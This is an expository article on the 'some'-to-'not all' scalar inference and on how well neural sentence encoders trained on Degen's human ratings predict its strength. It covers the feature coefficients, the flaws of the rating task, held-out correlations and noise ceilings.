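# Testing whether neural sentence encoders have learned which linguistic features strengthen a pragmatic inference

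## The inference from "some" to "not all" and the model under test

A scalar inference, also called a scalar implicature, is the step a listener takes from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one. Someone who hears "Chris ate some of the cookies" will usually conclude that Chris did not eat all of them. The same listener draws that conclusion less firmly from "Chris ate some cookies", although both sentences could describe the same event. Scalar inferences are part of pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

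Schuster, Chen and Degen (2019), in *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences*, trained a neural network to predict how strongly people infer "not all" from "some" in a given sentence. Its predictions were close to the human ratings, but it is harder to establish what they were based on, particularly whether the network had learned that a small word like "of" affects the strength of the inference.

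### Why listeners infer "not all"

Suppose there were four cookies on the plate. "Chris ate some of the cookies" is true if Chris ate one, two or three of them, and also if Chris ate all four. So "not all" is not part of the literal meaning, and listeners must get it from somewhere else.

The standard explanation goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, presents it as the listener's reasoning. The speaker said "some" when "all" was available, relevant and more informative. A speaker who knew that Chris ate all the cookies would have said so. The speaker does know how many Chris ate. Therefore Chris did not eat all of them. The conclusion depends on what the speaker knows. If the speaker just glimpsed Chris at the plate, the listener can conclude only that the speaker is unsure.

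A speaker can also cancel the inference. "Chris ate some of the cookies; in fact, Chris ate all of them" is slightly odd but not contradictory, whereas "Chris ate some of the cookies; in fact, Chris ate none" is a contradiction. Context can cancel the inference too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke, and she replies "Some athletes smoke". Gina conveys that she does not know, which leaves open whether all athletes smoke.

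The linguist Stephen Levinson held that listeners automatically draw the inference from "some" to "not all" unless something in the context blocks it. He argued that speech is a slow channel for information, and he assumed that working out a speaker's meaning from context takes effort. Because conversation still moves fast, he concluded that listeners must make the most common inferences without effort. Degen (2015), in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures*, objects that experiments show listeners combining several contextual cues very quickly, and that nobody has estimated how fast conversation should run if they could not. In the rival view, probabilistic pragmatics, the inference is a matter of degree. Listeners become more or less confident that the stronger statement is false, depending on cues in the sentence and its surroundings.

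If the inference is a default, people's ratings of its strength should cluster at the strong end, with a few exceptions. If it depends on context, the ratings should vary widely, and features of the context should predict them. Degen collected such ratings for sentences from recorded telephone conversations and found wide variation, along with several features that predict it. This variation gives a neural network something to learn; if the inference were strictly a default, there would be almost none to predict.

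One of those features is the partitive, the form with "of" in "some of the cookies". Degen explains its effect with a constraint that earlier linguists had described: the phrase after "some of" has to pick out a group that speaker and listener can already identify. A listener needs such a group to infer "not all", because the inference is that Chris left part of it. "Some cookies" may refer to cookies on a plate they both know about, or it may introduce cookies nobody has mentioned. The partitive therefore makes the inference more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and a listener who can see the plate may well draw the inference from "some cookies" too.

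### Why use a neural network

Linguists already had a formal model of this kind of reasoning. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe the Rational Speech Act model, in which a listener works backwards from an utterance to the situation that probably led the speaker to choose it:

P(situation | utterance) ∝ P(utterance | situation) × P(situation)

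The first factor on the right represents the listener's beliefs about how speakers choose their words, and the second represents what the listener believed before hearing the utterance.

Degen's worked example has four cookies and a character called Alex, who may have eaten any number of them from zero to four. The listener begins by giving each of the five possibilities a probability of 0.2. The speaker has three sentences to choose from, with "none", "some" and "all". A listener who took "some" purely literally would rule out zero and give the other four possibilities 0.25 each. Now take a speaker who knows that Alex ate all four. "All" would lead the literal listener to the right answer with certainty, "some" only with probability 0.25, so in the simplest version of the model this speaker says "all" four times as often, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A speaker who knows that Alex ate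 one, two or three has no true option except "some". Putting these numbers into the formula gives the probability that Alex ate everything, given that the speaker said "some":

0.2 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.06

The prior probabilities are equal, so they cancel. Reasoning about the speaker lowers the probability of four cookies from 0.25 to about 0.06, which is the model's version of "not all". If the listener already knows that Alex tends to finish any plate of food, "some" still lowers the probability of four cookies, but four may remain the best guess.

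The calculation is clear because a researcher supplied the five situations, the three sentences and the literal meaning of each sentence. It cannot distinguish "some of the cookies" from "some cookies" unless someone adds both forms to the list and specifies by hand how they differ. Schuster and colleagues say they took a different approach because Bayesian models of pragmatic reasoning require hand-specified features and a finite set of possible utterances, and the computation becomes intractable for arbitrary sentences.

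A related weakness of Grice's informal argument is that it works only if someone has already decided which alternatives to "some" count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reasoning applied to "several" would yield "not several", which listeners hardly ever infer from "some".

A neural network needs no such list. It accepts any sentence, and it can pick up whatever regularities help it predict the ratings. In exchange, it has no explicit reasoning step. No part of its design stands for a speaker, or for the sentence with "all" that the speaker might have chosen. If its predictions differ between the two cookie sentences, no researcher wrote that difference in, and inspecting the design will not explain it. (Researchers have also begun to combine the two approaches, Degen notes, by pairing pretrained language models with Rational Speech Act reasoning in tasks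 such as describing images.)

### What goes into the encoder and what comes out

A network computes with numbers, so it first represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, called a word embedding. Older methods look up each word's vector in a fixed table. The textbook *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) illustrates the drawback with the word "bank", which has the same vector in every sentence even though its meaning changes.

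Contextual embeddings fix this by giving each word a vector that depends on the other words in the sentence. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) introduced ELMo, an early system of this type. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) followed with BERT, a network that uses the words on both sides at every layer. They pretrained it on large amounts of unlabeled text so that other researchers could adapt it to their own tasks.

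A lookup table gives "some" the same vector in both cookie sentences, but BERT gives it different vectors because "of the" follows it in only one of them. BERT's vector for "some" may therefore contain some information about the partitive before any part of the system is trained on human ratings.

The next component is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a sequence one item at a time. It takes word vectors as input and, at each word, updates and outputs a hidden state, which summarizes what it has processed so far. A bidirectional LSTM makes a second pass from the end of the sentence to the beginning and joins the two results, so that each word's hidden state reflects the words before and after it.

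That leaves as many vectors as there are words, and a prediction is easier to compute from a single vector of fixed size. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-Attentive Sentence Embedding*, get there with attention weights. A small network gives every hidden state a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The sentence vector is then the weighted average

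m = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

where hₜ is the hidden state for word t and aₜ is its weight. With invented numbers, "Chris ate some of the cookies" might get weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.40, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.15. The hidden states at "some" and "of" would then make up 70% of the average. The weights come out afresh for each sentence, since the network computes them from that sentence's hidden states. Lin and colleagues go on to compute several such averages per sentence, each with its own weights, but one is enough for the present purpose.

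A sentence encoder is the whole chain that turns the words into a single vector. Schuster and colleagues add a final layer that converts this vector into one number, the predicted strength of the inference. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the LSTM, the attention component and the final layer to bring the outputs closer to people's ratings, without any explicit information about what a partitive is.

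### Association, dependence and use

An encoder of this kind can predict well for reasons that have little to do with the features linguists care about. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that their own model has so many parameters that it might have picked up accidental correlations. It therefore helps to separate three claims that the word "learned" often conflates, each stronger than the one before.

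**Association** means that the predictions vary with a feature. For the partitive, a researcher sorts a few hundred ordinary sentences by whether "of" follows "some" and finds a higher average prediction for the sentences where it does.

**Dependence** means that the predictions change when only the feature changes. For example, the network might predict 5 out of 7 for "Chris ate some of the cookies" and 4 for "Chris ate some cookies".

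**Use** means that an internal representation of the feature produces the change. The network's hidden states would contain a pattern that marks the phrase as partitive. If a researcher fed in "Chris ate some of the cookies" and replaced that pattern with its counterpart from "Chris ate some cookies", without changing the words, the prediction would fall from 5 to 4.

A model can easily satisfy the first claim and fail the second. One example is a model that outputs 6 if the phrase after "some" ends in a pronoun or demonstrative, such as "them" or "that", and 3 otherwise. In the telephone sentences that Degen collected, 26.8% of the partitives had a pronoun or demonstrative in that position, as in "some of them". The other sentences should have practically none, because "some them" is not English. The model would therefore give partitives an average of about 3.8 and everything else an average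 of 3.0, a clear association. But it would give both cookie sentences a 3, because the phrase ends in "cookies" with or without "of the".

The shortcut is plausible. A pronoun like "them" normally refers to something the speakers have already mentioned, and a known group of this kind supports "not all", so a model that relied on pronouns would gain some accuracy. Features that strengthen the inference tend to occur together in natural speech, so training on such speech does not necessarily teach a network to distinguish them.

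Dependence can also hold without use. Suppose a second model raises its prediction whenever the word "of" appears anywhere in the sentence. It passes the cookie test, but it would also raise its prediction for "Chris ate some cookies at the end of the day", where "of" has nothing to do with the cookies. The model represents the word "of" and doesn't use the partitive construction to make its predictions. A different pair of sentences would reveal this, if someone thought to try it. But nobody can list all of a real network's possible shortcuts beforehand, so a researcher who wants to establish use has to look at the network's internal states and change them.

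In one sentence of their abstract, Schuster and colleagues go from reporting that their model "inferred previously established associations" to suggesting that it "learns to use linguistic features". They had several kinds of evidence for the suggestion, including pairs of sentences that differ in only one feature, such as the partitive, but none of their analyses altered the network's internal states.

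## Human judgments: which features of a sentence predict the strength of the inference

Schuster and colleagues trained their encoder on ratings from Degen's corpus study, which was also their source for the list of features they hoped to find in the encoder. Any flaw in the study therefore affects both what the encoder learned and the standard they judged it by.

### Collecting the ratings

Degen took her sentences from Switchboard, a corpus of about 650 telephone conversations between strangers. She extracted 1,748 noun phrases with "some" and dropped 359 in which "some" comes before a singular count noun, as in "She stuck my name on some list", because "some, but not all, list" is not English. She also dropped 26 in which "some" stands alone, as in "Some say that coffee is healthy", because several of her features describe the noun that follows. This left 1,363. The singular cases almost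 never allow the inference, but her impression was that the bare ones usually do. Because she removed far more singular cases than bare ones, the remaining sample probably overstates how often "some" conveys "not all" in conversation.

She recruited 243 raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On each trial, a rater saw the target sentence in red and up to ten utterances that preceded it in the conversation. The same sentence appeared below in green, with "but not all" inserted after "some". The rater judged how similar the two statements were, from 1 ("very different meaning") to 7 ("same meaning"). Most sentences received ten ratings. If a listener has already understood "not all", adding those words should change the meaning little, so a high rating counts as a sign of a strong inference.

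Raters gave a mean score of 6.9 to the pair "I like some country music" and "I like some, but not all, country music". Hardly anyone who says the first sentence likes every country song, so "but not all" adds little information. The pair "That would take some planning" and "That would take some, but not all, planning" got a mean of 1.4. Adding "but not all" here suggests that there is a fixed amount of planning and that the job would use up part of it, and the original doesn't suggest this. The two original sentences are similar in form. Neither has a partitive, and "some" follows the verb in both.

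### The spread of the ratings

Across all the sentences, the mean rating was 3.9 and the median was 4. Of the individual ratings, 44.7% were above the midpoint of the scale and 46.6% were below it. Raters chose 1 more often (19%) than 7 (14.7%). These results don't fit the default view, on which high ratings should clearly outnumber low ones.

Degen argues against defending the default view by limiting it to ordinary contexts and setting the unusual ones aside. She says that nobody has defined an unusual context, and that discarding sentences with features that weaken the inference would raise the ratings without making them uniform. The partitives support her second point. They are the large group most favourable to the inference, and 67.8% of their ratings are above the midpoint, but 23% are below it and only a quarter are 7s. The partitive "I wish my mother had had some of those opportunities"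 has a mean rating of 2.4.

Grammar might also explain the low ratings, since questions, negation and "if" clauses can cancel the inference. Degen checked a random sample of 50 sentences and found two in such environments, both yes/no questions. Raters gave them 4.7 and 5.4, both above average. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that these environments produced the low ratings.

### The features and their coefficients

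Degen fitted a mixed-effects regression to separate the contributions of the features. Each feature's coefficient is how many points the predicted rating changes with that feature while the others stay at their average values. The regression also has random effects, which account for differences that the features do not explain, such as a rater who consistently gives high ratings or a sentence that is rated highly for other reasons.

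| Feature | What the coefficient compares | Sentences with the feature | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partitive | "some of" against plain "some" | 368 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Determiner strength | one more point of similarity when "some (of)" is removed | scale | −0.50 | 0.05 |
| Subject position | subject or topic against any other position | 257 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Previous mention | mentioned or inferable against new | 909 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
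| No modifier | unmodified noun against modified noun | 696 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Sentence length | one unit of log length | scale | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Sentences with a partitive have a mean rating of 5, compared with 3.5 for the others. In the regression, the partitive itself accounts for 0.91 of this 1.5-point difference. Most of the rest presumably comes from features that tend to accompany a partitive, such as a strong "some" or a group that the speakers have already mentioned. Degen's explanation for the partitive effect, that "some of" needs a group both speakers can identify, predicts this overlap.

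**Determiner strength.** "Some prospectors got the plague" has two readings. In its weak use, "some" introduces an unspecified number of prospectors. In its strong use, it means that some of the prospectors under discussion caught the plague and others presumably did not. The strong use presupposes a group to divide, so it should support the inference better.

Linguists have never agreed on a reliable test for distinguishing weak from strong "some". Degen therefore ran a separate study in which people rated how similar each sentence was to the same sentence without "some (of)". "But my son needed some money" means nearly the same as "But my son needed money", so this "some" is weak. "History books are pretty scary" makes a broader claim than "Some history books are pretty scary", so this "some" is strong. High similarity indicates a weak "some", so the coefficient is negative. The effect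 is smaller among partitives, where "some" is nearly always strong.

The predictor and the outcome are both similarity ratings, but their correlation of −0.51 can't arise only because some sentences keep their meaning better when edited, since that would make the correlation positive. A more practical weakness is that Degen had no strength ratings for the 99 phrases that end in a pronoun or demonstrative, such as "some of them", so she assigned them values drawn at random from the ratings of the other partitives. Leaving those sentences out did not change which effects were significant.

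**Previous mention.** Annotators of the corpus had classed each noun's referent as old, new, or inferable from the context. Average ratings rose from new to inferable to old, though many phrases about new things also received high ratings. Once a conversation has introduced a group, a listener can split it into the part the sentence is about and the part it leaves out. "I've seen some of them on repeats", where "them" refers to recordings of *Mission Impossible*, got a mean of 5.8. Degen merged the old and inferable classes for the regression.

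**Subject position.** Theories disagree about whether the inference is stronger when "some" is in the subject. On one account, the inference arises when the question under discussion concerns the phrase with "some". Speakers tend to put what the conversation is already about in the subject, so this account predicts stronger inferences there. A rival account ties the inference to the part of the sentence that supplies new information, which in English is usually the object, so it predicts stronger inferences from objects. An earlier experiment in Greek had found more inferences from subjects than from objects, and Degen's coefficient of 0.41 for subject position also favours the first account. "Some kids are really having it", with "some" in the subject, was rated 5.9.

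**Modification.** Participants rated inferences as slightly stronger, on average, for unmodified phrases than for modified ones, contrary to the theoretical expectation. A modifier can make a new thing identifiable ("the guy at the front desk" is clear even to a listener who has never heard of him), so modified phrases were expected to give stronger inferences. Degen traces the result to an interaction between modification and previous mention (coefficient 0.34). Based on the coefficients, previous mention adds about 0.48 points to the rating when the noun has no modifier and about 0.14 when it has one. Degen interprets this to mean that a modifier already makes the group identifiable, so previous mention adds less.

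By the same arithmetic, a modifier raises the rating by about 0.1 for new referents, as theory predicts, and lowers it by about 0.2 for old or inferable ones. Identifiability does not explain the decrease. *Some Pieces Are Missing* (Eiteljoerge and colleagues, 2018), a study of children's speech, offers a reason. In "I need some blue blocks", the word "blue" already picks out part of the set of blocks, so the contrast between some and all of them is less prominent. All of these differences are small compared with the partitive's 0.91, so a network that shows no effect of modification would depart only slightly from the human pattern. Degen's closing summary lists modified nouns among the things that strengthen the inference, but this contradicts her own regression, which Schuster and colleagues follow.

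These coefficients are associations in the sense introduced earlier, because Degen used sentences that already differed in a feature rather than changing the feature herself. For the partitive, she cites an experiment she ran with Michael Tanenhaus, in which people judged whether statements were true and drew the inference more often from "some of" than from plain "some". That result independently supports the claim that people respond to the partitive itself. She cites no comparable experiment in her discussion of modification.

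### How much the features explain

A coefficient can be reliable even if its feature accounts for only a small part of the variation. Degen reports two measures of how much the regression explains:

marginal R² = variance due to the features / total variance

conditional R² = (variance due to the features + variance due to the random effects) / total variance

In the final regression, the marginal R² is 0.14 and the conditional R² is 0.46. The features therefore account for 14% of the variance in individual ratings, differences among raters and sentences account for another 32%, and 54% is unexplained. The conditional R² was 0.27 before Degen gave each sentence its own baseline and let raters differ in how they responded to each feature. She takes the increase as evidence that sentences differ a great deal for reasons the features don't capture.

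The 14% is low partly because individual ratings are noisy. The features are better at predicting a sentence's average rating, which is what an encoder predicts. The simpler regression's predictions correlated at 0.66 with the observed averages, or about 0.44 when squared. So 0.44 is a fairer benchmark for an encoder than 0.14, though an optimistic one, because Degen fitted and scored the regression on the same sentences. The final regression reaches a correlation of 0.99 by fitting a separate number for each sentence, and it would have no such number for a new sentence.

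The listed features leave more than half of the variation in average ratings unexplained. Some of that is noise, because each sentence had only about ten raters. Degen suggests three other sources: whether the speaker seems to know if "all" is true, whether "all" is relevant to the conversation, and how likely "all" was to be true in the first place. The effect of the last is clear in individual sentences. For "There are some Kurds living in Iran", the regression predicted 3.4 but raters gave 5.0, presumably because they knew that Kurds also live in other countries. "All" is also implausible in "it's a brick house, with, uh, some wood", since no house contains all the wood in the world; the regression predicted 3.3 and raters gave 5.2.

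Anyone who uses the features as a reference standard has to allow for this. A network could predict the ratings fairly well from world knowledge and topic while making little use of the features. Its predictions could also be more accurate where they depart from the features. For example, a rating of 5 for the Iran sentence would be closer to the human rating and further from the regression's prediction. High accuracy and agreement with the known features are therefore separate findings, and a researcher needs evidence for each.

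### What the paraphrase task measures

The rating measures how similar two sentences are, and adding "but not all" can change a sentence in ways that have little to do with the inference.

Degen concedes that where "all" makes no sense, as in the planning example, a low rating might reflect an odd or ungrammatical edited sentence more than a difference in meaning. Such sentences belong near the bottom of the ranking anyway, because the speaker had no "all" to deny. The problem is more serious for the partitive, since "some, but not all, of the cookies" is a familiar phrase and "some, but not all, cookies" is stilted. If raters marked down stilted sentences, part of the 0.91 comes from the wording of the test. Having people rate the edited sentences for naturalness alone, and including those ratings in the regression, would show how large that part is.

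The edit can also change the question under discussion, which is the question the speakers are trying to answer at that point in the conversation. "We had some friends over as recently as Saturday night" (mean 3.4) might answer a question about how often the speaker entertains, but with "but not all" added, it seems to address which friends came. Degen accepts that this probably lowered some ratings, but she considers it compatible with her aim because the relevance of "all" helps produce the inference. That is a fair defence if the aim is to measure how strongly the sentence conveys "not all" in its context. It would not satisfy someone who wanted to isolate one step of the listener's reasoning, which Degen leaves to future work.

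A high rating can arise without any inference about the speaker. Raters already knew that not all Kurds live in Iran, so adding "but not all" introduced nothing they would dispute. The country music example may have scored 6.9 partly for the same reason. A model trained on these ratings learns when "but not all" would be redundant, whether because of the speaker's choice of words or because of common knowledge.

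A subtler problem concerns where "but not all" is inserted. *A Link Between Local Enrichment and Scalar Diversity* (Sun, Tian and Breheny, 2018) discusses the sentence "Exactly one player hit some of the targets". If a second player hit every target, this sentence is false when read literally, but "Exactly one player hit some but not all of the targets" can still be true. The insertion changes the logic of the whole claim, though Degen's sample of 50 suggests that such sentences are rare in telephone conversation.

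Before starting, each rater saw two practice sentences and was told that cases like one should get a high rating and cases like the other a low one. The example for a high rating was "I had some of the banana yogurt", in reply to someone who had found the raspberry yogurt gone and asked "Did you eat it all?" The example for a low rating was "There are probably some peanuts in the pantry", in reply to someone who asked whether there was any food in the house.

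One practice item has a partitive and the other doesn't, so raters could have learned to give "some of" a high rating, which could inflate the partitive effect. The items also differ in ways related to determiner strength and previous mention. "Some" after "there are" is typically weak, and nobody had mentioned peanuts, while yogurt was already the topic. Neither sentence has "some" in a subject before the verb, so the practice can't have taught raters a contrast in subject position.

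The practice items probably didn't create the whole partitive effect. Raters gave a partitive 2.4 and a non-partitive 6.9, which they wouldn't have done if they were following a simple rule, and the truth-judgment experiment found a partitive effect with a different task. But neither result shows how much smaller than 0.91 the coefficient would have been with neutral practice items. A re-run that gave half the raters a high-rated practice example without "of" and a low-rated one with it would show how much the practice mattered.

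Degen uses a simulation to address the possibility that people spread their answers over all seven options even if every sentence gives them the same strong inference. A random choice from 1 to 7 has a standard deviation of 2, so the average of ten such choices has a standard deviation of 2/√10, or about 0.6. If raters had answered at random, the sentence averages would have clustered around 4. They actually ran from 1.4 to 6.9, and 1.4 is about four standard deviations below 4. Random answers would also be unrelated to the partitive or to subject position.

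This rules out random answering, but raters could still have found the inference strong in every sentence, noticed slight differences, and exaggerated them to fill the scale. Degen raises the possibility that ratings would have clustered near the top if the study had included pairs with much larger differences in meaning. The percentages above and below the midpoint would then be weak evidence of how often listeners draw the inference, which weakens the case against the default view. The order of the sentences and the associations with the features would still hold, and the tests of the encoder depend mainly on these.

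### Later studies

Eiteljoerge and colleagues looked for the same patterns in the speech of five British children, aged two to five, and their caregivers. Trained coders, rather than raters, sorted each use of "some" by whether an inference to "not all" was impossible, implausible, possible or plausible, choosing the lower category when in doubt. Of the caregivers' 4,172 classifiable uses, the inference was plausible in 6.4% and either possible or plausible in 16.5%. For the children, the figures were 8.3% and 19.5%.

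The coders judged an inference plausible in 70.4% of the caregivers' partitives and 85% of the children's, but in only about 2% of the caregivers' other uses of "some" (calculated from the reported counts). Subject position also favoured the inference, though there were only 63 caregiver examples. The coders judged the inference implausible in most modified phrases.

Degen calls this study a replication in her 2021 talk, *Harnessing the linguistic signal in predicting within-scale variability in scalar inferences*. The study supports the direction of the effects in a very different kind of conversation, but its percentages cannot confirm the size of the coefficients, and Eiteljoerge and colleagues say their data are not directly comparable with Degen's. The coders also took the structure of the phrase into account and borrowed part of their scheme from Degen, so some of the link between partitives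 and plausible inferences may come from the coding. A second coder agreed with the first on 81% of the plausibility judgments in a subset, which shows that the scheme is consistent but not that it is independent of the hypothesis.

Studies that repeated the paraphrase task with tweets are closer to the original. In *Rates of scalar inferences beyond 'some'*, Breheny, Sun and Tian had 550 people rate tweets containing 28 different weak words, with 50 tweets for each word. They report replicating Degen's result for "some", but they found a far lower inference rate for the word than an earlier task had. That task presented sentences without context and asked directly whether the speaker meant to deny the stronger statement. The absolute rate evidently depends a good deal on how researchers ask about the inference.

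The share of high ratings also varies with the sample. Eiteljoerge and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chao Sun in which 64% of the ratings for 200 tweets with "some" were above the midpoint, compared with 44.7% in Degen's study. Sun suggested that a larger share of partitives might partly explain the difference. She had also removed questions, negations and "if" clauses, which would also raise the figure. When Schuster and colleagues re-ran Degen's task without the preceding conversation, the new ratings agreed only moderately with the originals.

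None of these studies re-estimated all the coefficients on new sentences with the original task. It is also uncertain how far the list of features applies to other words. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) cautions that features such as the partitive may be highly specific to "some" and "all". Degen and her collaborators have since collected parallel ratings for "or".

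## Held-out prediction: how well an encoder trained on the ratings does

Degen's regression can predict a rating only after someone has coded the sentence's features by hand, whereas the encoder takes just the words as input. If the encoder can still predict the average ratings of sentences it wasn't trained on, the words alone must contain much of the information that raters respond to.

### From words to a predicted rating

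A program first splits each sentence into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks and, for BERT, sometimes pieces of rare words. Schuster and colleagues cut off anything beyond 30 tokens. In their published code, *Implicature Strength Some*, that limit includes two markers for the start and end of the sentence.

Each token then gets a vector from GloVe, ELMo or BERT. GloVe is a lookup table with 100 numbers for each word, derived from how words occur together in six billion words of text, as Degen notes in *Harnessing the richness of the linguistic signal to predict pragmatic inferences* (2019), a talk on the project. ELMo and BERT adapt each token's vector to the sentence. BERT's base version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, and its large version has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token. Each layer produces its own vectors, so the researchers also had to choose a layer.

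Only the layers on top of BERT were trained on the ratings, so BERT's vectors reflect only its pretraining on general text. Li, Schuster and Degen, who reused this design for another word in *Predicting scalar inferences from “or” to “not both” using neural sentence encoders*, point out that it is more common to fine-tune BERT, which means adjusting its internal numbers for the new task.

Those layers begin with a bidirectional LSTM that has two levels, the second taking the hidden states of the first as its input. During training, a technique called dropout sets a random share of the values to zero, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. The attention component then averages the top hidden states into a sentence vector, as described earlier. A final layer turns this vector into a single number z and passes it through the sigmoid function:

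ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The output ŷ always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the human ratings run from 1 to 7. Schuster and colleagues therefore rescaled the ratings:

y = (mean rating − 1) / 6

The planning sentence's mean of 1.4 becomes 0.07, and the country music sentence's mean of 6.9 becomes 0.98. The formula 1 + 6ŷ converts a prediction ŷ back to the original scale.

Training minimizes the mean squared error over the N training sentences:

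loss = (1/N) × Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Squaring makes large errors expensive: a prediction that is two points off costs four times as much as one that is one point off.

Large language models have since made a more direct approach possible. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask reasoning models whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. They record the answer without training anything on human ratings.

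### Choosing among the variants

Schuster and colleagues randomly split the 1,362 sentences into 954 for training and 408 for the final test. They made all their design choices using the training sentences. In five-fold cross-validation, they split these into five parts, trained on four, measured the correlation between predictions and ratings on the fifth, and repeated this until they had held out each part once. They chose the variant with the highest average correlation.

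| Choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | GloVe, ELMo, BERT-base, BERT-large | ELMo and BERT beat GloVe; BERT-large chosen |
| Layer supplying the vectors | 1–3 (ELMo), 1–12 or 1–24 (BERT) | Higher layers did better |
| Sentence vector | Attention-weighted average, or the LSTM's final hidden state | Attention did better |
| Preceding conversation | Included or left out | Including it brought no gain and sometimes a loss |
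| Size of LSTM hidden states | 100, 200, 400, 800 | Little difference |
| Dropout rate | 0.1 to 0.4 | Little difference |

Higher layers of BERT and ELMo mix more information from the rest of the sentence into each token's vector. Schuster and colleagues take these layers' advantage as a sign that this information helps, but it is hard to tell which information matters. GloVe gives "some" the same vector in every sentence, but the LSTM above it can still combine "some" with a following "of", so a GloVe encoder could also learn about the partitive. BERT-large's advantage may come partly from grammar and partly from what its vectors contain about particular subjects, such as cookies, Kurds and brick houses.

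### The result

Schuster and colleagues then trained the best-performing design on all 954 training sentences and applied it to the 408 it had not seen. Its predictions correlated with the mean human ratings at r = 0.78, so they account for about 61% of the variance in those ratings (r² = 0.61). The correlation comes from one random split, so it has some sampling error; the usual formula for 408 sentences gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.82.

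The correlation on the training sentences was 0.99, according to the slides of Degen's 2021 talk. On new sentences it dropped to 0.78. Even the smallest LSTM in the table has about a million parameters, more than a thousand per training sentence, so it can fit individual sentences almost perfectly without learning anything general.

The predictions formed two loose clusters, one low and one high, as the human ratings do. They were less extreme, however, with almost all between 2 and 6, while the human averages in the full dataset ran from 1.4 to 6.9. A likely cause is the squared-error loss, which favours predictions near the middle when the network lacks the information to separate sentences. Suppose the network cannot distinguish two sentences, one rated 2 and the other 6. Predicting 6 for both gives squared errors of 16 and 0, a total of 16, but predicting 4 for both gives 4 and 4, a total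 of 8. The sigmoid does not explain the narrower range, because ratings of 2 and 6 correspond to outputs of 0.17 and 0.83, well within the values it can produce.

The correlation doesn't reflect this compression at both ends of the scale, because it measures only how closely the predictions follow a linear relationship with the ratings. Halving every prediction's distance from 4, for example, would leave r at 0.78.

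### How well could any model do?

No model can reach a correlation of 1 with these ratings, because each average comes from only about ten people, and another ten would have given a slightly different one. To put 0.78 in context, Schuster and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate how well the human ratings correlate with themselves. They randomly resampled the existing ratings for each sentence and correlated the new averages with the original ones. The correlation was about 0.93.

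The resampled ratings come from the same people as the original ones, so this is not the agreement between two independent groups. Suppose three unusually generous raters happened to get the same sentence. They would raise both its original average and its resampled average, and this error would count as agreement even though an independent group would not repeat it.

The 0.93 does allow a rough estimate of what an independent group would give. Set the variance of the original averages to 1, and let e be the share of it that is due to the chance selection of raters. Resampling adds a second dose of noise, of about 0.9e (slightly less than e, because ten fixed ratings vary a little less than the population they come from). The correlation between original and resampled averages is then

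1 / √(1 + 0.9e) = 0.93

which gives e ≈ 0.17. Two independent groups have only the remaining 0.83 of the variance in common, so their averages would correlate at about 0.83.

The more usual way to measure this is to split the raters. *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (2024) randomly divided the human ratings of each sentence into two halves, correlated the halves, and used the result as a rough upper bound for language models that rate plausibility. The bound is rough because both halves contain noise. A model that exactly predicted the average rating from an unlimited number of raters would have no such noise, so it could do better than a second group of people. With the estimate above, such a model would correlate with the ten-person averages at √0.83, or about 0.91.

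So 0.93 happens to be close to the ceiling for a perfect model, though it greatly overstates how well two groups of ten people agree. The encoder's correlation of 0.78 is a little below the estimated 0.83 for a second group. The encoder explains 0.61 of the variance, which is nearly three quarters of the predictable 0.83.

### Comparison with the hand-coded features

The other natural benchmark is the 0.66 that Degen's simpler regression scored, which also comes from comparing predicted and observed averages for each sentence. Degen tested the regression on the same sentences she had fitted it to, which gave it an advantage over the encoder, tested on sentences it hadn't been trained on.

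That advantage is probably small, because the regression has only eleven terms for the features and their interactions, too few to memorize 1,363 sentences. The regression has another small advantage because it includes a baseline for each rater, while the encoder has no information about who rated which sentence. Some sentences happened to get more generous raters than others, and the baselines alone gave predictions that correlated at 0.16 with the observed averages.

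The regression also used hand-coded previous mention and human ratings of determiner strength, neither of which the encoder had. The encoder still explained more of the variance, 61% against about 44%. It must therefore have picked up something from the words that the regression misses, such as facts about the world or combinations of features that the regression has no term for. Fitting the regression to the 954 training sentences and scoring it on the other 408 would make the comparison exact, but is unlikely to reverse the result.

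### The missing conversation

The best-performing encoder was not given the preceding utterances that Degen's raters had read, and adding them did not improve its predictions. This is surprising because previous mention, which strengthens the inference, depends on what was said earlier in the conversation.

The way the researchers added the conversation may explain why it did not improve the predictions. For GloVe and ELMo, they put it before the target sentence and fed both to the LSTM. For BERT, they supplied it as a second document and kept only the target sentence's vectors. The conversation could then affect the prediction only by changing those vectors, and BERT had not been trained for this task. In both cases the text could run to 150 tokens, of which perhaps one or two showed that the speakers had already mentioned the group. 954 examples are few for learning which tokens those are.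 In an earlier version of the paper, *Harnessing the richness of the linguistic signal in predicting pragmatic inferences*, Schuster, Chen and Degen (2019) also tried using only the last two or five utterances, with no improvement.

Perhaps the raters had ignored the conversation too. To test this, Schuster and colleagues repeated Degen's experiment without the conversation. They recruited 680 people, who each rated 20 or 22 sentences, so that every sentence again got ten ratings.

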